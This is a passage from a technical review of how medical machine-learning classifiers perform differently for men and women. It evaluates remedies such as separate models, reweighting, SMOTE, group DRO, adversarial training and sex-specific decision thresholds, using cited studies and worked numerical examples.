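The networks had higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms for women, so the threshold alone does not explain the gap. Klingenberg and colleagues also checked whether the women were more severely ill, which would make the disease easier to detect. Two of three clinical scales showed no difference between the sexes. The third showed slightly more severe illness in men in six of the ten splits, which should have made men's cases easier to detect.

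They suggest several other explanations, though none is established as the cause. Men's brains may tolerate more damage before symptoms appear, in which case the healthy men in the study would have looked more like patients. Men may also have more varied forms of the disease, or more dementia caused by damaged blood vessels. There is some support for greater variety, since the brain regions the network relied on varied 10% to 30% more among male patients than among female patients.

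The gap is also less certain than the published p-values suggest, because their calculation assumes that 50 overlapping experiments are independent. With about 63 patients of each sex, the difference in sensitivity is about 1.7 standard errors.

The lung cancer model Sybil gives stronger evidence that a gap can favour the smaller group. It estimates a person's risk of the disease over six years from a chest CT scan. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested its one-year score on 5,911 scans from a US screening trial. Men supplied 58% of the scans, and 10% of each sex's scans showed cancer.

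Sybil's AUROC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. At a threshold with 90% specificity overall, it found 66% of women's cancers and 53% of men's. The significance test did not account for many people having more than one scan, but the gap would still be about 2.6 standard errors if each person were counted only once.

Gaur and colleagues then looked for differences between the men and women that could explain the gap. The men had smoked more and were more likely to have done hazardous work without a mask, but the gap remained when comparing people with the same history. Among people of similar height, the gap fell to about 0.04 and was no longer significant. However, height is hard to separate from sex, because only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches, compared with 76% of the men.

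The most informative comparison was with another model trained on data from the same trial, which used only small blocks of the scan around lung nodules (spots that may be cancerous) and had an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes. Sybil uses the whole scan, and earlier work had shown that it can predict a patient's sex, height and weight from the scan. It may therefore rely on features outside the nodules that are more useful in women. This remains a hypothesis, and earlier tests of Sybil on other patients found no sex gap in AUROC.

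### Unequal signs and unequal labels

Equal numbers also do not help if the measurements are more informative for one sex. In the heart-failure data, one input was ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. It averaged 31% among men who died and 39% among men who survived. For women the averages were closer, at 38% and 42%, and the values varied more. If the values are roughly normally distributed, ejection fraction alone would have an AUROC of about 0.71 for men and 0.59 for women. If the other inputs do not make up for this, the result is what Chen and colleagues call noise, which adding more records of women does not reduce.

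Medical tests can have the same limitation. Straw and colleagues cite evidence that standard criteria for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, miss one in five heart attacks in women. Straw and Wu cite research in which albumin, a protein made by the liver, predicted death better in men than in women.

Labels can also differ in quality. Suppose the classifier for the invented dataset has a true AUROC of 0.88 for women, but 24 of the 120 women recorded as events do not have the condition and score like other healthy women. The measured AUROC would be about 0.80. Missed events matter much less when events are rare. If 30 women with the condition were among the 2,880 recorded as healthy, the measured AUROC would still be about 0.88. An auditor who can recheck only some labels should therefore start with the recorded events in the smaller group.

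The chest X-ray collections probably contain many wrong labels, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. One known error is that the software records no disease when a radiologist writes "no change from previous". Weng and colleagues found that performance improved considerably when they chose an image labelled as diseased for each patient who had one, instead of a random image. They interpret this as a sign of wrong "no finding" labels. But their choice also removed images of patients before or after an illness, which may be harder to classify. Neither explanation is evidence that the labels are worse for one sex.

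### Why a shared model can force a compromise

If the signs of an event differ between men and women, the developer can train a separate model for each. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) shows why this sometimes works better than adding sex as an input. In its example, a high value of a feature always means an event in the larger group and never in the smaller group. A linear classifier multiplies the feature by a single weight, so a weight that is right for one group is wrong for the other. Adding group membership as an input shifts all of a group's scores by the same amount, but both groups still share the weight. No such classifier can be right more than half the time in both groups at once.

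Dwork and colleagues prove that, for both linear models and decision trees of limited size, there are datasets on which the best shared model has an average loss at least 0.25 higher than the best pair of separate models. A shared decision tree of unlimited size can match separate trees, because it can split on sex first and then treat men and women differently. A shared linear model can do the same if the developer adds the product of sex and each feature as extra inputs.

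Their procedure for separate models has three steps:

1. For each group, train several classifiers that flag different numbers of people.
2. Choose a joint loss that combines errors with whatever difference between groups the developer wants to limit, such as a difference in missed events.
3. Pick the combination of classifiers, one per group, with the lowest joint loss.

Training a separate model for each group improved performance on many of the 47 public datasets tested and reduced it on far fewer. But the test had no data on sex or race, so it used the first yes-or-no feature in each dataset to define the groups. The results show that separate models can help in general, but not how often they help when the groups are men and women.

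### When separate models cost more than they gain

Each separate model is trained on fewer people. Suppose the average difference in a measurement between people with and without the event is larger in women than in men. In the invented dataset, an estimate of this difference from women alone is right on average but has a standard error of 0.093. A shared estimate has a standard error of 0.037, but most of the data come from men, so on average it lies about 85% of the way from the women's true value to the men's.

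For women, the separate estimate has the lower expected squared error if the true difference between the sexes is more than 0.10 standard deviations. This break-even point is the standard error of the difference between the men's and women's estimates, √(0.093² + 0.040²). With a tenth of the data, which would include only 12 women with the event, the break-even point would be 0.32 standard deviations.

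Ejection fraction in the heart-failure data is a borderline case for separate models. It separated patients who died from those who survived by about 0.78 standard deviations in men and 0.35 in women, a difference of 0.43 with a standard error of 0.26. A separate estimate for women is probably better for this measurement, but the difference could be chance.

The experiments broadly fit this trade-off. In the larger coronary dataset, training on women alone raised women's accuracy from 85% to 91%, and training on men alone left men's accuracy at 86%. In the heart-failure dataset, separate models did worse than the original shared model for both sexes. Klingenberg and colleagues halved their balanced set of brain scans to match the amount of data each separate model would have, and accuracy dropped so far that they did not train separate models.

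*Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Kerr, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports clear gains from separate models on a small dataset. The models predicted which aneurysms, or bulges in the body's main artery, would rupture or need repair. The data covered 378 men, 65 of whom had one of these events, and 159 women, 36 of whom did. In each of five random splits, the researchers held back 20% of the patients for testing.

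Averaged over the splits, separate models raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87 for women and from 0.72 to 0.82 for men. The team also trained a shared model on equal numbers of men and women, choosing men whose aneurysms had similar diameters to the women's. In that comparison, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78 for women and from 0.64 to 0.71 for men.

These gains are hard to trust. The general model's average AUROC for women is 0.80 in one comparison and 0.67 in the other, a difference larger than either improvement. Each test set had only about seven women with an event. The general model's results are also inconsistent. If the test sets had the same mix of patients as the whole dataset, about 44% of the pairs used to compute the overall AUROC would compare a man with a woman. Even if the model ranked all those pairs correctly, AUROCs of 0.80 for women and 0.72 for men would give an overall value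 of at most 0.85, but the published average is 0.86.

Bölgen, Polat and colleagues (2026), in *CBCT-based volumetric assessment of the maxillary sinus in temporomandibular disorder*, used the size of the sinuses beside the nose to detect a jaw disorder, and report that separate models for men and women "generally improved the results". Their data covered only 127 people, and 54 of the 95 women had the disorder, compared with 7 of the 32 men. Labelling every woman ill and every man healthy would be right for 62% of people, while labelling everyone healthy would be right for 52%. Separate models could therefore improve accuracy by reflecting how common the disorder was in each sex, even if the sinus measurements were useless.

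Separate models also gain little when the shared model can already tell men from women and adapt to each. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (2023) compared shared and separate classifiers for predicting people's professions. Among people who worked as models, the shared classifier recognised 81% of the women and 43% of the men. Separate classifiers barely changed this gap, from 38.70 to 38.68 percentage points, and widened the gap for architects from 1.9 to 2.9 points. One plausible reason is that text about a person usually reveals their gender, so the shared classifier had already learned any separate patterns the data supported.

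Sex may not be the best way to divide the data, either. In tests on arrest records, *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) found that dividing people into two groups by a combination of race, sex and age gave more accurate separate models than dividing them by one chosen attribute. An algorithm suggested the combination by searching for groups that would benefit from their own model.

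Dwork and colleagues recommend transfer learning when a dataset has few events among women. In transfer learning, a model for one group also draws on data from the other. A developer could train a model on everyone and then adjust it using women's records, which keeps most of the precision of the larger sample while allowing women's patterns to differ. Dwork and colleagues also warn that some jurisdictions forbid using different models for men and women, or weighting the same information differently by sex, in decisions such as hiring.

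## Reweighting, oversampling and fairness terms in training

Discarding men's records wastes data, and training a separate model for women gives that model few events to learn from. A developer can instead keep every record and change how much each one counts. The simplest way multiplies each record's penalty by a weight, so a record with a weight of 3 counts as much as three identical records. Other methods add copies or artificial records, adjust the weights during training, or add a term to the penalty that discourages differences between the sexes.

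### Four sets of weights

Weights can balance several things:

- Weighting by class gives events and non-events the same total weight.
- Weighting by sex gives men and women the same total weight.
- Weighting by combination gives a quarter of the weight to each of the four groups: men with the event, men without it, women with it and women without it.
- Weighting for independence gives each combination the weight it would have if the event were equally common in both sexes. Women are 30% of the invented dataset, so they would then have 246 of the 820 events. They have only 120, so each counts 246/120 = 2.05 times.

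| Weighting | Man, event | Man, non-event | Woman, event | Woman, non-event | Women's events, share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2% |
| By class | 6.1 | 0.54 | 6.1 | 0.54 | 7.3% |
| By sex | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0% |
| By combination | 3.6 | 0.4 | 20.8 | 0.9 | 25% |
| For independence | 0.82 | 1.02 | 2.05 | 0.96 | 2.5% |

Weighting by class does not increase the weight of women's events relative to men's, which still have 85% of the weight on events. Weighting by sex mostly adds weight to healthy women. Only weighting by the combination of sex and class gives women's events a large share of the weight, but it has two drawbacks.

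### Heavy weights on a few records

When the four combinations of sex and outcome count equally, each of the 120 women with the event has as much influence as 52 healthy men. A flexible network can lower its total penalty considerably by memorising these women, which does not help it recognise the event in anyone else. A healthy woman wrongly recorded as having the event also counts as much as 52 healthy men.

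The weights also make estimates less precise. In the previous section's example, the standard error of the estimated difference between events and non-events was 0.037 standard deviations on the original data. Giving each combination equal weight raises it to 0.051, because half of the estimate now depends on women's records. This is still much lower than the 0.091 that resulted from discarding records to reach the same balance.

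### Scores that no longer match real frequencies

The weights also distort the scores. If each event has r times the weight of a non-event, the odds of the event in the weighted data are r times too high, so the classifier's log-odds rise by ln(r). When each combination of sex and outcome has the same total weight, r is 9 for men and 24 for women, and both sexes appear to have a base rate of 50%.

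In the example with a single measurement, a man and a woman who both measure 2 would each score 88%, although their true risks are 45% and 24%. If the hospital kept its 30% threshold, it would raise about 2,600 false alarms instead of 340.

The correction divides the odds by r. For a score s, it gives

corrected score = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

With r = 9 for the man and r = 24 for the woman, the two 88% scores return to 45% and 24%. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) with the general formula for adjusting scores when only the base rates change.

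If the classifier is flexible and has plenty of data, the correction cancels the effect of the weights. Weighting therefore helps only classifiers that have to compromise between the sexes. In the earlier example with one adjustable number, weighting by sex moves the compromise from 1.3 to 1.5, as discarding men's records did.

The formula assumes that training shifts the scores by exactly ln(r), which may not hold for real classifiers. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) cites Caplin and colleagues' finding that reversing the shift fails on a trained binary classifier. A developer should therefore check the corrected scores on held-out records, separately for each sex, and recalibrate them if necessary. With only 24 events among women in a validation set, women's odds will still be uncertain by at least 20%.

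Another option is to build the correction into the network. *Fair-Net* (Datta and Swamidass, 2022) gives a small network two outputs. One learns from events and non-events weighted equally within each sex, and the other learns from unweighted records so its scores remain usable as probabilities. Training uses both outputs, but predictions come only from the unweighted one.

On data about reoffending and credit-card default, this network had higher F1 scores and better calibration for both sexes than the alternatives. Separate networks for each sex usually did badly because they had too few records. But most of the alternatives used weighted training, which damages calibration unless corrected, so the improvement in calibration is partly due to the choice of alternatives.

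### Who pays for equal treatment

Kamiran and Calders proposed weighting for independence, a common fairness remedy. It shifts each group's log-odds to what they would be if both groups had the overall base rate. In the invented dataset, the log-odds shift by −0.22 for men and +0.76 for women.

This has the same effect as hiding sex from the classifier in the earlier example. Women's sensitivity rises and men's falls until the two are equal, and a given score no longer means the same risk for both sexes.

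Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. They generated 10,000 records at a time, trained six types of classifier with and without the weights, and repeated this 3,000 times. In the simulation closest to the invented dataset, the smaller group had 20% of the records and a base rate of 7%, and the larger group had a base rate of 10%.

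The weights cut the share of missed events in the smaller group by 11.2 percentage points and raised it in the larger group by 2.0 points, narrowing the gap from 15.8 points to 2.6. But the larger group has many more events, so in a population of 10,000, the classifier would find about 16 more events in the smaller group and miss about 16 more in the larger one.

The result was worse when the smaller group had the higher base rate, as women would in a mostly male dataset on a disease that is more common in women. The smaller group's share of missed events rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three quarters of the narrowing of the gap came from this increase rather than from better detection in the other group. The smaller group is harmed most because the overall base rate is close to the larger group's, so the smaller group's scores have to move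 further.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every simulation, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not notice any of this.

The simulations assumed correct labels. If doctors had missed half of the events among women, as in the earlier example of label bias, raising women's scores would partly correct the error. The simulated classifiers could distinguish the groups only through an explicit group variable, so an image classifier that infers sex imperfectly may respond differently.

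### Copies and artificial records

Instead of giving a record more weight, a developer can put copies of it in the training data. Twenty copies have about the same effect as a weight of 20, including the risk of memorising. SMOTE, which the previous section described briefly, tries to reduce this risk by creating new records that resemble the real ones without repeating them. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, set out the rule. To add events among women, the program would:

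1. Pick a woman with the event.
2. Find the five other women with the event whose measurements are closest to hers, and choose one of them at random.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Create a record that lies that fraction of the way from the first woman to the second.
5. Repeat until there are enough events.

If the first woman is 50 with a blood pressure of 140, the second is 60 with a blood pressure of 150, and the random number is 0.3, the new record is a woman of 53 with a blood pressure of 143. Creating 200 such records would raise women's base rate in the invented dataset from 4% to 10%.

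Standard SMOTE treats all 820 events as one class regardless of sex, so about 85% of its starting points would be men. A woman's nearest neighbour might also be a man, and the new record could then combine male and female data. Restricting the search to women avoids this. But every new record still lies between the records of two of the 120 real women, so SMOTE cannot add a form of the disease that none of them had.

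The evidence that SMOTE improves classifiers is weak. Intharah and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that new variants beat the original in 79% of the comparisons published by the variants' inventors. Independent studies found much smaller gains when the classifier was strong and its threshold had been tuned. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications create the artificial records before splitting the data into training and test sets. Some test records are then mixtures of training records, which makes the test too easy. Straw and colleagues' heart-disease study probably had a related problem.

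In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They made events as common as non-events in the training data by discarding non-events, copying events or using SMOTE. None of these methods improved AUROC, and SMOTE lowered it by 0.01. All three made the predicted probabilities less accurate. An earlier simulation study, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found the same for logistic regression, and that moving the threshold gave a similar balance between sensitivity and specificity to resampling.

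Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is more favourable to SMOTE. In tests on five datasets with ensembles of decision trees, SMOTE usually improved the separation of events from non-events by enough to outweigh a small loss of calibration. Recalibrating on real data repaired SMOTE's scores, but the correction formula did not, because SMOTE changes what events look like as well as how common they are.

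These studies balanced events against non-events and did not examine gaps between men and women, but they suggest that SMOTE is unlikely to teach a classifier much more about women's events than weighting would.

### Copying one group's events

Balancing all events can leave a small group's events as scarce as before relative to everyone else's. Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, therefore copied only the events of one chosen group. Their procedure was:

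1. Add between 0 and 19 copies of the group's events to the training data, and train a model for each number of copies.
2. Recalibrate each model's scores on a validation set that has no copies.
3. Choose each model's threshold using the F1 score and balanced accuracy for all patients.
4. Keep the three models with the highest balanced accuracy, and from these choose the one with the highest AUC-PR for the group.
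5. Use that model only for patients from the group.

One task was to predict which breast cancer patients would die within five years. The original model found 62% of the deaths among Asian patients, and the model trained with copied events found 78%. For patients in their forties, the figure rose from 58% to 75%.

Afrose and colleagues got about the same results without making copies, by multiplying the weight of the group's events. This raised sensitivity for Asian patients to 80%. Weighting deaths more heavily in every group made almost no difference. This fits the correction formula, because the recalibration cancelled a shift that applied to everyone but not one that applied only to the chosen group.

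Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the same effect as lowering the threshold for that group. Afrose and colleagues did not use the method on men or women, whose results were already similar. Men were only 0.6% of the breast cancer records, about 1,200 people, so the similar results are further evidence that a small group does not always do worse.

### Training on the worst-off group

All the weights so far are fixed before training, although the developer cannot know in advance which group will do badly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020, adjusts them as training goes on. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all records, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss. With the four combinations of sex and event as groups, it works as follows:

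1. Give each group a weight of 0.25.
2. Take a small batch of records and calculate the average loss for each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small number that sets the speed, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the weighted sum of the groups' losses.
5. Repeat with new batches.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the losses are 1.2 for women with the event, 0.8 for men with it, 0.1 for healthy men and 0.05 for healthy women. After one step, the weight of women with the event rises from 25% to 26.7%. It keeps growing relative to the other groups' weights as long as women with the event have the highest loss.

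Group DRO responds to a group's high loss in the same way whether the classifier fits the group poorly or the task is harder for it. In the example with one adjustable number, suppose that women's records also contain noise that adds 0.3 to their loss at any setting. Group DRO with two groups, men and women, would set the number to 1.65, where both losses are 0.42. Compared with equal weights, women's avoidable loss falls from 0.25 to 0.12 and men's rises from 0.25 to 0.42. If the noise added 1 or more, group DRO would set the number to 2, the same value as training on women's records alone.

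A network that can memorise its training records drives every group's training loss close to zero. After that, neither fixed loss weights nor weights that change during training have much effect.

### Penalising differences between the sexes

A developer can also add the gap itself to the training penalty:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × gap

The gap might be the difference between the average score of men with the event and that of women with the event, and λ sets how heavily the gap counts in training. Networks learn from small batches, and a random batch of 64 records from the invented dataset has a 46% chance of including no woman with the event, which leaves no gap to calculate. Developers can avoid this by drawing batches with equal numbers from each combination of sex and outcome, which amounts to weighting by combination.

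Adversarial training, which the previous section introduced, tries to remove information about sex from the network's shared layers. These layers turn the input into a list of numbers. One output predicts the disease from this list, and another, the adversary, predicts sex from it. Each training step then does three things:

1. It adjusts the adversary to predict sex as well as possible.
2. It adjusts the disease output and the shared layers to predict the disease better.
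3. It passes the adversary's correction back to the shared layers with the sign reversed, so that they change in the direction that makes sex harder to predict.

If the adversary can do no better than chance at predicting sex, the list contains little information about sex that it can use. But features that reveal sex may also reveal the disease, as Knopp and colleagues' study of leg artery images suggested, so removing them can make the diagnosis worse. In Raumanns and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, adversarial training often favoured men.

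### A pneumonia classifier before and after

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, combined balanced batches with an adversary. They used 26,684 chest X-rays, 57% from men, and tested on 1,000 images, with 250 sick and 250 healthy people of each sex. Each result uses the average score of five networks and a single threshold for both sexes, chosen on validation data.

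| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases (of 250) | 45 | 35 | 50 | 49 |
| False alarms (of 250) | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.851 |

The gap in specificity narrowed from 7.3 to 2.5 percentage points, while the gap in sensitivity widened from 2.0 to 5.6. Two thirds of the narrowing of the specificity gap came from extra false alarms among men. The network also found more cases in men, but their AUROC hardly changed. A lower threshold for men would have the same effect. The gain for women was smaller but more useful, since they had slightly fewer errors of both kinds and a higher AUROC.

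Whether this is fairer depends on how the classifier is used. Haupt and colleagues point out that missed cases may matter more in screening, while false alarms may matter more where they lead to unnecessary antibiotics or admissions.

They also tested balanced batches and the adversary separately. The AUROC gap was 0.045 originally, 0.027 with balanced batches alone, 0.003 with the adversary alone and 0.026 with both. The adversary looks more effective, but its interval (−0.044 to 0.049) overlaps heavily with the one for balanced batches (−0.018 to 0.073). The intervals for the gaps in sensitivity and specificity are about 13 to 15 points wide, so the changes in those gaps could be largely due to chance.

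### Editing sex out of the image

Another approach tries to remove the signs of sex before the classifier sees the image. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a network to redraw X-rays from the NIH collection with an adjustable setting, where 0 keeps the patient's sex, 1 makes the image look like the other sex, and 0.5 aims for neutral. A separate classifier recognised sex with an AUROC of 0.997 on the original images and 0.83 on the neutral ones, so the neutral images still contained much of the information about sex.

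They then trained disease classifiers on the neutral images and compared them with classifiers trained on the originals, with and without balanced sampling. The table gives the median over 15 findings.

| Training images | AUROC for the worse-off sex | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.760 | 0.031 |
| Original, balanced sampling | 0.749 | 0.030 |
| Neutral | 0.746 | 0.026 |

Editing the images narrowed the gap by 0.005 but lowered the AUROC for the worse-off sex by 0.014 and the average AUROC from 0.802 to 0.776. The spread of AUROC between groups did not differ significantly across methods, so the study gives little reason to prefer the neutraliser to balanced sampling, or either to ordinary training.

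Hu and colleagues, who invented the method, reported a sex gap of only 0.006. When Solomon and colleagues retrained that version, sex was still almost perfectly recognisable, yet the disease classifier did no better than chance. Since the images had barely changed, the classifier's failure probably comes from a fault in the training rather than from the method itself.

### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

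A new method can look good because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the ordinary classifier. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tried to remove this advantage by tuning every method on each dataset, which took over 10,000 GPU hours. For ordinary training, they chose the version whose accuracy came closest to the best seen for each group.

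They compared men and women on three of their seven image collections. The tasks were recognising wavy hair in celebrity photographs, classifying the ethnicity of faces, and judging whether a person's face was visible. Each cell gives the accuracy for the worse-off gender in percent, followed by the gap in percentage points.

| Method | Wavy hair | Ethnicity | Visible face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8, gap 6.8 | 66.3, gap 0.9 | 64.3, gap 4.3 |
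| Resampling | 83.4, gap 7.0 | 64.5, gap 1.9 | 64.1, gap 4.5 |
| Group DRO | 83.5, gap 6.3 | 65.2, gap 0.6 | 64.1, gap 4.1 |
| Adversarial training (LAFTR) | 83.7, gap 6.9 | 65.6, gap 1.8 | 68.6, gap 2.8 |
| Penalty on the gap (GapReg) | 83.2, gap 5.9 | 64.1, gap 1.9 | 62.2, gap 6.3 |
| Random image changes (RandAugment) | 83.9, gap 6.8 | 67.7, gap 1.4 | 64.9, gap 3.8 |

Group DRO narrowed the gap in all three tasks, but only by lowering accuracy slightly for the worse-off gender and more for the other. Adversarial training clearly helped in only one task. Resampling did about as well as group DRO on two of the tasks, and neither method improved accuracy for the worse-off gender over ordinary training.

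The most reliable method was RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness. It distorts the training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, to keep the network from relying on incidental details. It raised accuracy for both groups in all seven collections, though the gains were often small and the gender gap in the ethnicity task widened.

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of opioid addiction treatment, compared simple weighting with training under an explicit limit on group differences. It compared groups by race and age, not sex. The two methods gave similar results by race. Across three types of classifier, the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients was 1.4 to 4.5 points after weighting and 1.1 to 4.9 points after constrained training. Weighting was less dependable by age.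 It cut the gap from 10.8 to 2.6 points for logistic regression but widened it from 5.3 to 7.5 for gradient boosting, and the narrower gaps often came with more errors for at least one group.

Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Different Horses for Different Courses* that results for these methods depend on the settings, the choice of input variables and the random numbers used to start training, so a comparison under one set of conditions can unfairly favour one method. Adversarial training is especially sensitive to its starting point. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* therefore trained with 100 different starting points and kept the model with the best combination of performance and fairness. The best of 100 attempts will usually look better than it is, unless the researchers test it on patients who played no part in the choice.

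## Separate decision thresholds for men and women

A developer can also leave the trained classifier unchanged and adjust only the score at which it flags a person. Separate thresholds for men and women suit a classifier that ranks people equally well within each sex but gives one sex lower scores. This was the usual pattern in the 117 chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested.

### How to choose the thresholds

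The standard version of the method comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). In practice, a developer would:

1. Score a validation set in which every person's sex and true outcome are on record.
2. Choose the measure to equalise and a target value, such as a sensitivity of 63%.
3. For sensitivity, list the women with the event from highest to lowest score, and go down the list until it includes 63% of them. The score at that point is the women's threshold. Then do the same for men.
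4. For the false positive rate, do this with the people who do not have the event.
5. For precision, list everyone of one sex, calculate the precision at each place in the list, and take the lowest score at which it still meets the target.
6. Check all three measures on a separate test set.

The table applies this to the classifier that infers sex in the earlier single-measurement example, keeping the men's threshold at 30% and changing only the women's.

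| | Men, 30% | Women, 30% | Women, 14% | Women, 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events flagged | 439 of 700 | 52 of 120 | 75 of 120 | 46 of 120 |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 43% | 63% | 38% |
| False alarms | 296 | 44 | 135 | 31 |
| False positive rate | 4.7% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Precision | 60% | 54% | 36% | 60% |

A threshold of 14% for women equalises sensitivity and the false positive rate, because the measurement separates events from non-events equally well in both sexes. Compared with the shared threshold, it finds 23 more women with the event and produces 91 more false alarms. Equal precision requires a threshold of 36% for women, which finds six fewer women with the event than the shared threshold.

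Separate thresholds can also correct a score that reflects different risks for men and women. If the classifier in the example cannot infer sex, a score of 30% corresponds to a true risk of 35% for men and 17% for women. To flag everyone with a true risk of at least 30%, a hospital would need a threshold of 26% for men and 48% for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same problem in COMPAS, where women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. They also mention anecdotal evidence that some judges already discount women's scores.

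### What a threshold cannot change

Changing a group's threshold moves it to a different point on its own ROC curve but does not change the order of the scores, so women's AUROC in the example is 0.92 at all three thresholds. When a classifier ranks women less accurately, as in the anorexia study, lowering their threshold can equalise sensitivity only by producing more false alarms.

If the average measurement among women with the event were 1.5 instead of 2, women's AUROC would be 0.86. A threshold that found 63% of their events would wrongly flag 12% of healthy women, compared with 4.7% of healthy men.

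Hardt and colleagues call matching both error rates "equalized odds" and matching only sensitivity "equal opportunity." Two fixed thresholds are enough for equal opportunity. Equalized odds may require some random decisions, because the two ROC curves may not meet at any useful point. In this example, the developer could flag every man with a measurement of at least 1.77 and a random 8% of the other men. Men's sensitivity would stay at 63%, and their false positive rate would rise to 12%, the same as women's. About 460 more men would receive false alarms, and the classifier would detect no additional events in either sex.

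Under equalized odds, the group that a classifier serves worst limits performance for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives the organisation using the classifier a reason to collect better data on that group. But until the organisation does, the rule harms men without helping women, which is hard to defend in medicine.

### The heart-attack study

The largest test of separate thresholds for men and women is in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026). The paper used a 2022 US telephone survey of 442,067 people, 5.7% of whom said they had been diagnosed with a heart attack. It used classifiers to identify these people from their answers about age, sex, smoking, general health and other matters.

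The researchers first removed two inputs that often follow a diagnosis, a chest scan and a history of angina or coronary heart disease. This lowered AUROC from about 0.89 to 0.84 for all ten classifiers. For the fairness tests they mainly used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from each variable and from some pairs of variables. They set one threshold on validation data to detect at least 85% of past heart attacks overall, and repeated the experiment on five random data splits.

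With that threshold, the classifier detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. These figures differ by 13.6 percentage points, but the average gap over the five splits was 12.8 points, and the paper does not explain the difference. The researchers then compared several remedies. The table gives gaps in percentage points and all other figures as percentages.

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Reweighted training | Sex removed from the model |
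|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, everyone | 84.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Specificity, everyone | 67.9 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 64.8 |
| Gap in sensitivity | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 14.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Gap in precision | 3.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

Separate thresholds nearly closed the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate, but the gap in precision almost doubled. The results for XGBoost were almost the same. Reweighting with Kamiran and Calders' weights for independence did about as well as separate thresholds, as one would expect if the weights mainly shift each sex's scores. Removing sex from the model left about a third of the sensitivity gap, probably because other answers, such as height and weight, also indicate a person's sex.

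Overall sensitivity hardly changed, so the separate thresholds mostly shifted missed cases from women to men. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, among about 5,000 people with a past heart attack in each test set, the classifier found about 150 more women and 140 fewer men when it used separate thresholds. It also raised about 1,300 more false alarms.

Separate thresholds for age bands had much larger drawbacks than those for men and women. They reduced the sensitivity gap from 60 points to 7, but specificity fell from 68% to 56% and the precision gap grew from 2 points to 15.

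The shared thresholds from 2022 also worked on the 2023 survey, where the ten classifiers detected between 85.5% and 86.2% of past heart attacks. These results combine men and women, so they do not show whether sex-specific thresholds would work as well on a later survey.

An important limitation for screening is that the study's classifiers were designed to detect people who had survived a heart attack and knew about it. If doctors overlook more heart attacks in women, as the research on troponin suggests, the study counts some women with a past heart attack as healthy and omits them from its sensitivity figures.

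### Why the precision gap grew

An identity in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains the wider precision gap. It rearranges the earlier formula for precision to give the false positive rate F in terms of the base rate b, the precision P and the sensitivity S:

F = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − P) / P] × S

If two groups have the same sensitivity (S) and false alarm rate (F) but different base rates (b), then precision (P) must differ too, unless the classifier raises no false alarms or detects no events.

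This is why the classifier in the first section, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% for both sexes, had a precision of 57% for men and 33% for women. Matching the men's precision at the same sensitivity would require a false positive rate for women of (1/24) × (0.43/0.57) × 0.6 = 1.9%. If the ROC curves are the same for both sexes, no threshold can achieve this.

In the heart-attack study, the published figures imply base rates of roughly 7% for men and 4% for women. Under the shared threshold, women's lower false positive rate partly made up for their lower base rate. Separate thresholds removed that advantage. With them, about 16% of flagged men and 9% of flagged women had actually had a heart attack.

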